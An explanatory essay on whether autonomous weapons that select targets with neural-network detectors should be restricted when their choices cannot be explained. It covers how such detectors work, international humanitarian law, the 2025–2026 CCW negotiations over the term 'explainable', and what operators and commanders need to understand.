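# Explainability as a test for permissible weapons: judging weapons that choose targets with neural networks

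## How a target-recognition network works and why its choices are hard to explain

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. United Nations texts use the term lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. The definition doesn't specify the type of software, but some newer designs rely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. Often nobody can explain in usable terms why such a network picked one object over another, even with full access to its code, a problem known as opacity. Explainability is roughly the opposite, the degree to which a given person can account for a system's outputs in terms they can understand and use. Some states, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups want weapons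 restricted or banned when nobody can explain why they choose their targets.

Most autonomous weapons now in service raise no such difficulty. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, describes the common types. An anti-radiation missile homes on radio emissions typical of radar stations and jammers. Some anti-tank munitions track heavy vehicles by seismic or acoustic signals or by high-frequency radar, and the close-in guns that defend against missiles rely mainly on the speed and heading of approaching objects. One sentence can explain why such a weapon fired, for example that the object was transmitting like a radar or was coming in fast on a threatening course. Many of these weapons have been in use for decades, most contain no AI, and Wood calls the question of explaining them "moot". Explanation becomes difficult when the criterion is something that no engineer can write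 down as a frequency or a speed, such as what an armoured vehicle looks like from the air.

### One image, from pixels to engagement

The running example is an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft with a camera and a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into the target. The operator marks a search area on a map and sets a time limit before launch, but nobody approves the target after that. Only the onboard detector can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor. It is a neural network that marks objects in a sensor image and gives each a label and a score.

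Target-recognition networks use ordinary technology. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested eight ready-made detectors on military vehicles seen from the air and from the ground. Six were from the YOLO series, which processes a whole image in a single pass, and two were from the DETR family, which uses the transformer design also used in language models.

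Suppose the munition's camera delivers a frame of 640 by 640 pixels. Each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the frame enters the network as 1,228,800 numbers. The first layer slides small filters across it. A filter three pixels wide and three high has 27 weights, one for each colour at each position. At every stop the program multiplies the 27 pixel values by the 27 weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero:

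a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b)

A filter with positive weights on its left side and negative weights on its right gives high values where a bright patch lies to the left of a dark one, so it marks vertical edges. A pattern that produces high values in some part of the network is called a feature. The second layer applies the same arithmetic to the output of the first, so its features are combinations of edges, such as corners and stripes. Dozens of layers later, the features are larger arrangements. A person might recognise a few of these as a row of road wheels or a gun barrel, but many do not correspond to anything that has a name.

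The last layers turn the earlier layers' output into candidate objects. Each candidate has four numbers that define a box in the image and, for every possible label, a number z, which the program converts to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If an object at the edge of a field has a z of 2.0 for "armoured vehicle", its score is 0.88. The program discards duplicate boxes around the same object and compares the score with a threshold that the developers set at 0.80. Because 0.88 is higher, the guidance software takes the box as its aim point and the munition dives.

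A score of 0.88 can safely be read as an 88 per cent chance that the object is an armoured vehicle only if someone has compared the network's scores with outcomes and corrected the scores, and only in surroundings like those of the comparison. The threshold is one of the few numbers in the chain that a person chose deliberately. If it had been 0.90, the same vehicle would have gone unharmed. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed targets, and Wood explicitly assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will accept the missed targets.

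### Where the weights come from

Suppose the detector has twenty million weights. Nobody typed them in. The developers start from random values, or more often from a network that someone has already trained on everyday photographs, and feed in thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around vehicles and labelled them. For each batch of pictures a formula called the loss, L, yields one number for how far the network's boxes and labels lie from the human ones. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program shifts all twenty million a little that way:

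w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The developers choose the pictures, the arrangement of the layers, the loss and the step size, and the final weights result from the training.

This procedure does not separate the features that make something an armoured vehicle from those that merely tend to accompany one. If most of the armoured vehicles in the training pictures stand on churned mud and most of the lorries on tarmac, a filter that picks up mud, a spurious cue, lowers the loss just as a filter for turrets does. More varied pictures would help, but military ones are scarce. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* warns that models trained on civilian datasets may do poorly in military use and describes recognising military vehicles as a considerable challenge. Military pictures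 can also lack variety. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, found that a set of drone images of military scenes they worked with did not account for the variety of real-world conditions; their own work covers thermal imagery and night conditions.

An officer who wants to know why the network selected this vehicle will learn little from reading the code. The code contains instructions to multiply, add and pass on the result, and with different weights it could detect sheep instead. But a single weight in the thirtieth layer means nothing by itself, because its effect depends on all the values that reach it from earlier layers. An engineer could print out the billions of multiplications behind the 0.88. The printout would show completely and correctly how the score arose, but the officer still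 wouldn't know whether the turret or the mud had raised the score, or whether a combine harvester on the same mud would have scored 0.85. Engineers can produce more usable explanations afterwards with methods such as saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its supposed importance to the output. However, these are separate calculations and may not match what the network computed.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales demonstration in which an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm that he said could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Detectors have improved since, and one video is weak evidence about error rates. But although viewers could see that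 the output was wrong, they couldn't tell from it why the algorithm had treated the person and the tree alike. The reason might have been their upright shape, their shadows, or something about the car park.

### Secrecy, expertise and complexity

People call a system a "black box" for several reasons, and the remedies are largely unrelated. One reason is secrecy. A manufacturer may keep the network's weights as a trade secret, and an army may classify the threshold and the test data because an enemy who knew them could work out how to hide. Disclosure solves this problem, and a government could disclose the munition's details to its own lawyers and commanders while still keeping them from its rivals.

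Lack of expertise is a different obstacle. The munition's operator may have every file but not understand any of them. Training helps, and so does being able to phone an engineer.

The third obstacle is the complexity of the learned function. Even the engineer who built the detector, with full clearance and access to every file, cannot say why it gave the vehicle at the edge of the field a score of 0.88. Only this obstacle is opacity in the strict sense, since it remains when access is complete. Anyone drafting a rule has reason to distinguish the three obstacles, because a duty to hand over source code addresses secrecy but does not explain the score.

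Wood also distinguishes two kinds of complex program. Some have too many interlocking parts for a person to work through in practice, although someone could in principle. Others, in which he includes deep neural networks, present "genuine barriers to understanding". This seems a little too strong for the example detector, since every intermediate value in it can be inspected. But we lack a translation from those values into statements about turrets and mud, and we don't know whether a faithful one exists for every output.

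### Four properties that can come apart

Explainability is one of several qualities people want from a weapon of this kind, and debates often conflate it with the others. Holland Michel (2020) tried to clear up some of this confusion in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The study starts from the demands that AI should do what people expect of it (predictability) and that it should do so for intelligible reasons (understandability). UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), described "significant ambiguity" about what either term meant and a lack of clarity about how anyone could measure or enforce the appropriate level.

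Part of the difficulty is that a system's predictability and understandability depend on the operators' capacities and the surrounding environment as well as on the machine. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) sums up the earlier study as finding that the two qualities are "not static or universally measurable". A claim that the munition is predictable therefore has to specify for which operators and in what environment.

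Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do in given circumstances. Reliability is how consistently it performs as intended under stated conditions. If the detector misses every vehicle with snow on it, a crew that knows this can predict its behaviour in snowy weather, but the detector is too unreliable to use then. If it correctly marks 97 out of 100 armoured vehicles in desert trials, it is fairly reliable in the desert, but nobody could have predicted which three it would miss.

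The 97 successes also don't rule out failures in other conditions. GCSP's *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) predicts that AI-enabled weapons will share the reliability problems of self-driving cars, including latent failure modes, faults that stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger them. It also argues against generative AI in weapons because of its uncontrolled non-determinism, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. The example detector doesn't have this problem, since the same pixels always give the same 0.88, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because a moving camera hardly ever captures the same pixels twice.

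The desert detector is also reliable without being explainable, since it marks the right vehicles but nobody knows which features it uses. An anti-radiation missile, by contrast, is easy to explain, but the person who launches it may not know which radar will be transmitting when it arrives. In a working paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the ICRC (2019) more generally called their consequences unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the timing of the attack. That uncertainty comes from the surroundings, so a simple rule does not help with it. Wood nonetheless thinks that predictability is what matters for the simpler weapons, and that a soldier who knows when a weapon will work properly and when it won't may not need to know why.

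Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards which data, model version, settings and human decisions led to an output. Suppose the munition transmits its last frames before impact and the unit records the software version, the threshold and the search area. Engineers can then rerun the detector and reproduce the 0.88, but this doesn't explain why the detector produced it. If the munition transmits nothing, the explosion destroys the evidence, as it would for a weapon with a one-line rule. Spazian and colleagues list what people need to establish after an attack: why the system behaved as it did, why its use had the effects it had, and whether those responsible reasonably anticipated them and took reasonable steps to avoid undue harm. Investigators can start from a good record, but they can establish only some of these things from it.

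### What the law requires of an attacker

The law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law or IHL, already governs any attack with the munition. Its basic rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. They appear in the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, and according to the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) they are also customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty. None of the three mentions explanation. They concern what attackers aim at, what they verify and what they expect to happen. (Article 36 adds a duty to examine, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances.)

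Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The detector's label is much cruder. A burnt-out hull may score 0.88 as an armoured vehicle even though destroying it would offer no military advantage, and an armoured ambulance may score as high. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. The threshold is in a sense the developers' attempt to express doubt as a number, but it measures doubt about the label, not about legal status. Article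 51 also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective.

Once a target is lawful, the proportionality rule prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". People have to forecast both the harm and the advantage. The munition's detector puts a box around a vehicle but gives no estimate of who is in the house behind it. The commander must therefore judge the likely harm in advance, for every place in the search area where the munition might find something and throughout its flight. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether an AI-enabled attack is acceptable if nobody can predict its outcome, or determine with acceptable reliability whether it complies with the proportionality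 rule. Keeping the search area small and the flight short makes the forecast easier, whether or not anyone can explain the detector.

Article 57 assigns most precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians, and when several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least. They must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit it. Attackers who discover, even after an attack has begun, that they have chosen an unlawful target or would cause excessive civilian harm must call the attack off or pause it. With the example munition, the attacker can do this only while someone is watching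 the video and the radio link holds. If jamming cuts the link, the attack depends on the detector and on what the planners verified before launch.

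## Proposals to ban or restrict weapons that cannot be explained

The existing rules on attacks do not require weapons to be explained, and some governments and organisations have tried to add such a requirement. Most of the negotiations have taken place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular types of weapon, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked there on "elements of an instrument", wording that states could later put into a treaty or a weaker agreement.

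The proposals differ most in how they treat a weapon that nobody can explain. The strongest would ban all states from using it. Under others, states should try to make it explainable but break no rule if they fail. Some proposals apply to the weapon itself and others to a particular use of it. Hardly any specify who should receive the explanation.

### The ICRC's proposed ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Its main reason was the danger of indiscriminate effects. The ban would cover both the design of a weapon and its use, so a state could break it by building a weapon whose effects nobody could explain in any setting, or by launching over a town a weapon whose effects people understand well only in the desert.

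This wording requires people to explain the weapon's effects, not each output of its software. The effects of the example munition are an explosion in a certain place and whatever it destroys. A commander who knew nothing about weights or features could partly explain those effects by saying that the munition hit a vehicle because the vehicle was in the search area and looked enough like an armoured one. If that is enough, "explained" adds little to "predicted". If the explanation must also establish whether the turret or the mud raised the score, the ban would cover the munition and probably most other weapons that rely on a neural network to pick targets. The ICRC's sentence doesn't specify which standard applies or who receives the explanation, and the recipient matters because an engineer and a commander would be content with different accounts.

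Five years later the ICRC gave explanation a more modest role. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the group's draft. One was a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person. The other would let autonomous weapons target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. The ICRC traced this limit to the drafts of May and December 2025. The example munition could satisfy both proposals if its detector marked only tanks and similar vehicles. On explainability, the ICRC asked states only to keep a clause already in the draft. It argued that this clause, together with a ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, puts the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks into practice.

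### From "anticipated and limited" to "explainable"

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does not contain the word "explainable". Its closest provision prohibits using autonomous weapons if their "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

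This prohibition applies to how a weapon is used. A state might lawfully launch the example munition over open steppe for ten minutes but not over a suburb for three hours. The planners need to predict what the munition will hit, but they don't need to be able to explain its choices. If trials show that the detector mistakes one combine harvester in fifty for an armoured vehicle, the planners can keep the munition away from farmland at harvest time, even if nobody knows why it makes the mistake. An anti-radiation missile is easy to explain, but it could fail the same test if its users cannot foresee what it will hit. A separate paragraph of the December text applies to weapons themselves and prohibits any that are "inherently indiscriminate".

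The December text is a little more specific about people than the ICRC's proposal. For autonomous weapons, states should ensure that "those responsible for their use" can adequately anticipate and control the effects. They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces" and train personnel in the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions. A display with the box, the label and the 0.88 might well count as an understandable interface, because an operator can understand what it shows without learning why the score is high. States should also use tests and training to ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", but that provision doesn't specify by whom.

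In the draft report of July 2026 the chair restored four terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. France and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed their return, so earlier texts seem to have included the terms before the December text left them out. In early August the chair suggested removing the qualifier "adequate", which some had found ambiguous, and extending the clause to cover the weapons' effects as well as their operation. Under the revised clause, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in a predictable and reliable way, and that its functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

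This clause was more demanding in one respect than the ban the ICRC proposed in 2021. It covered a weapon's functioning as well as its effects, and explaining the functioning requires some account of the detector. But the clause had much weaker legal force. It applied throughout the weapon's life cycle, but it used the verb "should" and did not forbid a state to use a weapon that it had failed to make explainable.

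### The September 2026 debate

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and reached the clause on the Wednesday. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic, unofficial transcript of that morning's session. More than a dozen states, including Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Austria, Mexico and Spain, wanted to keep the word "explainable". Fewer states opposed it, but they included the United States, China, India and Israel, and any one of them could have blocked the report under the consensus rule.

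Russia objected that nobody had established what the terms meant or how states would apply them. Its delegate offered to work on definitions but saw a problem with mentioning the terms before they were defined. The United Arab Emirates also found no agreed technical or legal definition, and preferred the simpler test of whether those in charge understand the system well enough to make informed decisions. Norway answered that the group was only gathering starting points for later work and that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. Norway's answer seems fair for a list of elements, but it would be a poor one for a treaty that could require a state to scrap a weapon.

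The next day a speaker from Nottingham University supplied definitions, according to the United Nations transcript. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Explainability would mean understanding the weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under the same conditions. The second definition does not resolve the main difficulty, because "understanding" an output might mean knowing when to expect it or knowing what caused it.

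Pakistan made the fullest case for the four terms by connecting each to a duty elsewhere in the draft. Someone has to determine, from the effects they anticipate, that an attack will comply with the law. They can do this only if the weapon's behaviour is predictable, and that determination is useful only if the weapon is also reliable. Pakistan argued that without traceability and explainability, states could not fulfil the draft's duties to hold individuals accountable and investigate possible violations after a strike. Brazil divided the terms in the same way.

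This argument implies that explainability matters mostly after an attack, so it doesn't show why anyone would need an explanation before launch. Italy's delegate gave a reason to need one earlier, saying that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps developers and users find and correct biases. If the engineers of the example munition learned that its detector relied on churned mud, they could add pictures of tanks on tarmac and tractors on mud to the training data before anyone launched the munition.

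The American delegation objected to the whole paragraph containing the clause, arguing that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon. It proposed instead that states should, as appropriate, ensure that people can understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and can use it in compliance with the rules on attack. States would do this by testing and evaluating the weapon's reliability. The American version does not include the words "predictable", "explainable" or "traceable". A good test report might satisfy this version even if the engineers who wrote the report could not explain any of the weapon's detections.

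India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two, which it said were not terms of humanitarian law and had unclear consequences for weapon design. China wanted to keep only "reliable", arguing that states have different national and military circumstances and that international rules should not reach too far into their domestic affairs. Israel proposed to delete the second half of the clause, partly because requiring predictable effects might suggest more certainty than the law demands.

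Israel also wanted to remove "anticipated" from the prohibition on use. It argued that the law obliges attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm from the information they have, and that the unexpected often happens in battle. Utrecht University's delegation, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, replied that the duties of proportionality and precaution presuppose an ability to foresee the effects of an attack. The university's argument seems stronger, because a planner who cannot foresee the effects at all has nothing to weigh against the military advantage. But it supports requiring a reasonable forecast, not a guaranteed one. It also concerns predictability, and the delegation did not offer a similar argument for explainability.

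Ireland answered the more general objection, that the clause went beyond existing law, by saying that existing law sets only a minimum. It pointed to the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which contains engineering requirements that no general rule of humanitarian law prescribes. The ICRC cited the same protocol, in which one article restates general rules and the next four add specific ones for mines and similar devices. The protocol shows that the CCW's parties can write technical rules when they want to. Explainability may be harder to specify than the features of a mine, though, because an inspector can check whether a mine destroys itself after a set time but has no comparable way to check whether an officer has understood a neural network.

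### "Adequately", and to whom

Several supporters of the clause thought it too absolute. France said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary with machine learning, and asked to add "adequately" before "predictable, explainable and traceable". Turkey similarly said that nobody can guarantee the predictability of a learning system, or of any complex system. Singapore and Japan also supported a qualifier. Norway didn't think a qualifier was strictly necessary, because no reader in good faith would take the clause to demand certainty, but it was prepared to consider one.

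Australia tied the qualifier "adequately" to a purpose. In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate argued that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. This is an improvement, since a reader can at least ask whether a given explanation would help a commander decide. Without a stated purpose, the state that wants the weapon can interpret "adequately" however it likes. Even with one, a commander might reasonably say that a table of error rates informs the decision better than any account of the detector's features.

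Only the United Kingdom proposed that the clause specify who must be able to understand the explanation. It wanted a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs to be explainable to those who make decisions about its development and use. For the example munition, these would include the official who approves it for service and the commander who authorises a launch. They would not include investigators, courts or the family of someone the munition killed by mistake. The British wording is therefore a poor match for Pakistan and Brazil's argument from accountability, which concerns people who need an explanation after the strike.

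The UK was also willing to drop "traceable". It explained that technical specialists use the word to mean the ability to reconstruct the life cycle, data and decision logic behind an output, not the ability to follow a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The UK considered the specialists' meaning close to explainability. Its concern about confusion was justified, since India had used the word in another sense that same morning, when it asked for weapons to be traced throughout their life cycle to keep them from terrorists. But merging traceability with explainability would lose a distinction, because engineers with good records can reproduce a score without being able to explain it.

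To get round the dispute, Utrecht's delegation suggested distributing the substance of the four terms through the rest of the document. For traceability, it proposed a new sentence recommending that states keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to review how a weapon had functioned. It thought the existing references to understanding a weapon's effects, capabilities and limitations would largely cover explainability. The proposal would have served traceability much better than explainability. It would be clear whether a state had the logs, but a crew can understand a detector's limitations without any explanation of its choices.

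### The final draft and the adopted report

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September that dropped "explainable" but kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable". In the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the terms as agreed legal language, and said he had tried to clarify what the terms required in this context. He had also rewritten the opening of the paragraph so that states would ensure that people *can* understand the weapon, because it is hard to ensure that they do.

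Chile regretted that explainability no longer had equal standing with the other three terms, and Stop Killer Robots saw no reason for the deletion. Nottingham University's speaker thought the remaining terms were incomplete without it. Chile was still ready to join the consensus. Most of the disappointment delegations expressed that day concerned another deletion, that of a paragraph against manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that states cannot use in compliance with humanitarian law. Peru, which had supported explainability on the Wednesday, now listed reliability, predictability and traceability among the elements it valued. The supporters of explainability were evidently unwilling to lose the whole report over the term.

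The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The following week, the chair presented it to the committee preparing the CCW's next review conference, the periodic meeting where the parties decide on future work. According to his summary, published in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. He mentioned none of the four terms, so his summary does not show whether negotiators restored "explainable" on the last evening. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations.

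Two statements made shortly before the adoption affect how much the report can require. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's understanding that a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it chooses among a class of targets. The chair distinguished this from a specific group of targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The example munition counts when a unit sends it to look for any armoured vehicle in an area. It may well not count when the unit sends it against one tank company that a reconnaissance team has identified, even though the detector would be the same and just as hard to explain.

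The other statement came from Turkey, which joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations. Turkey added that nothing in the report should oblige states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. On that reading, a government that explained its detector could still withhold the material behind the explanation.

### No mandate for a treaty

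In the report, the group recommended that the review conference in November 2026 endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and the ICRC had urged states to begin negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion.

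*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the CCW's parties could not agree at the conference on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. No treaty obliges a state to make its autonomous weapons explainable.

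### National and alliance rules

Governments also make rules for their own forces, and here the United States has been less averse to the word than it was in Geneva. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 covers the design and use of autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Designers must also, in proportion to what could go wrong, choose technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators. The directive thus relies on some personnel to give explanations and requires less of operators, who need to understand the controls and the status of the system.

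This policy does not formally contradict the American position in Geneva. A department can require something of its own engineers without accepting that international law requires it, and it can amend or waive its policy without asking other governments. But the directive weakens the claim that "explainable" is too obscure a word for weapons designers to work with, because American officials have put it into instructions for them.

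NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021, one of which is "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications are to be appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods and procedures. It covers every military application of AI, from logistics software to weapons. It concerns the application rather than a particular attack, and it doesn't specify who should understand what. The allies who asked for "adequately" in Geneva were in effect asking for the same latitude that "appropriately" already gives them in NATO.

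The British rules come closest to specifying who must understand a weapon. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, implements five ethical principles the ministry published in 2022. Under the principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs, and the means of achieving this must be an explicit part of the design. Like the UK's similar proposal in Geneva, this leaves officials to decide which individuals are relevant and how much each needs to understand. For the example munition, the ministry might decide that the engineers should examine individual detections, while the commander needs to know only the terrain and weather in which the detector works.

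## What operators and commanders need to know before an attack

How much a person needs to understand about a weapon depends on the choices they make. A commander chooses whether to launch the example munition, over what area and for how long. After launch, an operator watching the video can still call off the dive, as long as the radio link holds.

Engineers can give the operator and the commander three kinds of information. They can explain a single output, for example by saying that the turret contributed most to a score of 0.88. They can describe how the detector generally behaves, such as that it relies heavily on the ground around a vehicle. Or they can state the weapon's operating limits, meaning the target types, places, times, weather and surroundings for which it has been tested and approved, along with the error rates from those tests.

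### The operator's questions

The operator mainly wants to know whether the object in the box is really an armoured vehicle, and can usually judge this better from the video than from an explanation of the output. If the video clearly shows a combine harvester, the operator should stop the attack, whatever produced the score. An explanation is more useful when dust or distance obscures the object, but only if the operator can check the reasons it gives. Carroll, writing in 2026 for The Forge, an Australian defence website, suggests that instead of calling a vehicle "hostile with 95% confidence", a system might list the movement patterns, radio emissions and recent locations that contributed to the label. An operator could compare those with other reports. But the munition's detector uses only pixels, so an explanation could at most show which part of the image contributed to the output.

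The operator also needs to know what conditions make the detector fail. In their foreword to *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission on military AI, two Dutch ministers name the main ones: training data that don't match the situation on the ground, and deliberate manipulation. Trials can identify many of the conditions, such as snow or smoke. Where nobody has run a trial, a general account of how the detector works can help. An operator who knows that the detector relies on churned mud will distrust it at a building site. But such accounts can go out of date. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who work on data science for the Dutch armed forces, warn in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that the explainability of object detectors often degrades when the data change.

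Commanders can measure whether there is time to stop an attack without an explanation of why the network chose the target. Suppose the munition starts its dive 400 metres from the target at 50 metres a second, and cannot pull away in the last second. It hits after eight seconds. If the video and the operator's command each take half a second to travel, the operator has six seconds to decide, and reading an explanation would leave less time to watch the video. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the general problem of machines outpacing human checks at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

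### The commander's questions

When the commander decides whether to attack, the detector has not marked anything yet, so there is no individual output to explain. The commander has to know what the munition may strike in the area during its flight. This requires a general account of the weapon, including objects it may mistake for targets, such as burnt-out hulls and armoured ambulances, and intelligence about which of these are likely to be there.

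Only tests can establish how often the detector errs there. Suppose again that it mistakes one combine harvester in fifty for a target, and that the munition passes over twenty harvesters before it finds anything else. The chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. This figure is correct only if the mistakes are independent. If wet mud causes them and all twenty harvesters are in the same wet field, the real risk could be far above 33 per cent, while on dry ground it could be close to zero. The commander doesn't need to know why the detector marked any particular harvester, but a general explanation that included mud as a cause of mistakes would be a good reason to distrust the calculation.

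The commander must also know which precautions are still available. The commander can shrink the search area, shorten the flight, wait until the farm workers have gone home, keep an operator watching the video or use a different weapon. To choose among these, the commander needs to know the munition's controls and tested limits. Nearly all of these precautions must be taken before launch. This supports the recommendation in a US Army War College Press monograph (2026) that the American military define appropriate human judgement for the whole engagement and not fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon.

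### Opacity as a breach of the law

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, argue that a lack of transparency can itself put a state in breach of the law of armed conflict, though they accept that no rule mentions opaque AI. They reason that armed forces want autonomous weapons because these react faster than people and keep working when the enemy jams the radio. Forces will want to use them in crowded, changing places that programmers cannot describe in rules, so developers turn to machine learning. Machine learning makes a weapon's behaviour harder to understand and foresee, but the duties of proportionality and precaution depend on foresight.

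The law requires commanders to take account of the available intelligence, the characteristics of each weapon and the surroundings, though, as Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge, it does not punish bad luck or a reasonable mistake. For an artillery shell, the surroundings that matter are mostly wind, visibility and distance. With a learned detector, the commander also has to consider how many soldiers, civilians and vehicles are present, how small changes in the scene affect performance, and what the enemy might do to fool it. A commander who doesn't understand how these factors affect the weapon can take fewer effective precautions.

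Kwik and Van Engers think a commander needs "a reasonable understanding" of how the weapon will work in the situation, and that knowing how inputs affect its behaviour is probably enough. They don't expect anyone to interpret the detector at the moment of launch, which they think would be unrealistic with lives at stake and impossible for most commanders without an expert beside them. Developers should do this earlier and pass on the weaknesses they find, if necessary as instructions not to use the weapon in certain conditions. They give the example of a Patriot air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war. A main cause was that the designers had paid too little attention to finding its weaknesses, so the operators didn't know about them.

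This concession narrows the argument considerably, because the paper's conclusion concerns "fully opaque" AI that offers no degree of interpretability, and the example detector probably offers some. Engineers cannot translate its weights into reasons, but they can show it a tank on tarmac and a tractor on mud and see how the scores change. The argument therefore supports a duty to investigate how a detector behaves much more strongly than it supports a duty to explain each detection.

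Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy, demands more in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He argues that commanders can hardly verify a target if they don't know what information made it a target and how the system weighed it. His argument is convincing for targeting aids, which propose targets to a person who then decides. If the software suggests a house because of phone records the commander has never seen, the commander has no other evidence to check. The argument is less convincing for a tank detector with a camera, since a person can verify the target on video without knowing how the detector identified it.

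### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood thinks explanations are valuable mainly to people other than operators and commanders. Designers can use them to check whether a system responds to the right things, and troubleshooters to find out why it went wrong. During an unsupervised attack they have "zero value", because nobody is there to read them. Wood doesn't expect much from explanations before launch either. No one knows at what angle or in what light the weapon will encounter its targets, so a full list of the factors that might affect its choices would be too long to use, and a shortened list might omit the one that matters.

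Wood worries that explanations may do harm if a person can intervene. A brief explanation may leave out the feature that the system is misreading. A detailed one takes time that the operator doesn't have and may require a computer scientist's training to understand. Operators who have seen the system perform well may also start to treat its explanations as justifications and stop noticing the flawed ones.

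Wood's other objection is that an army buying a system with built-in explanations may conclude that anyone with general training can run it, and that explainability may become a "check box" for permissible use. *Controlling Command*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, argues that systems which provide clear, explainable reasoning should be authorised for combat. Unless officials also check who can understand the reasoning, such a standard could become a check box that a manufacturer meets with a heat map the crew can't interpret.

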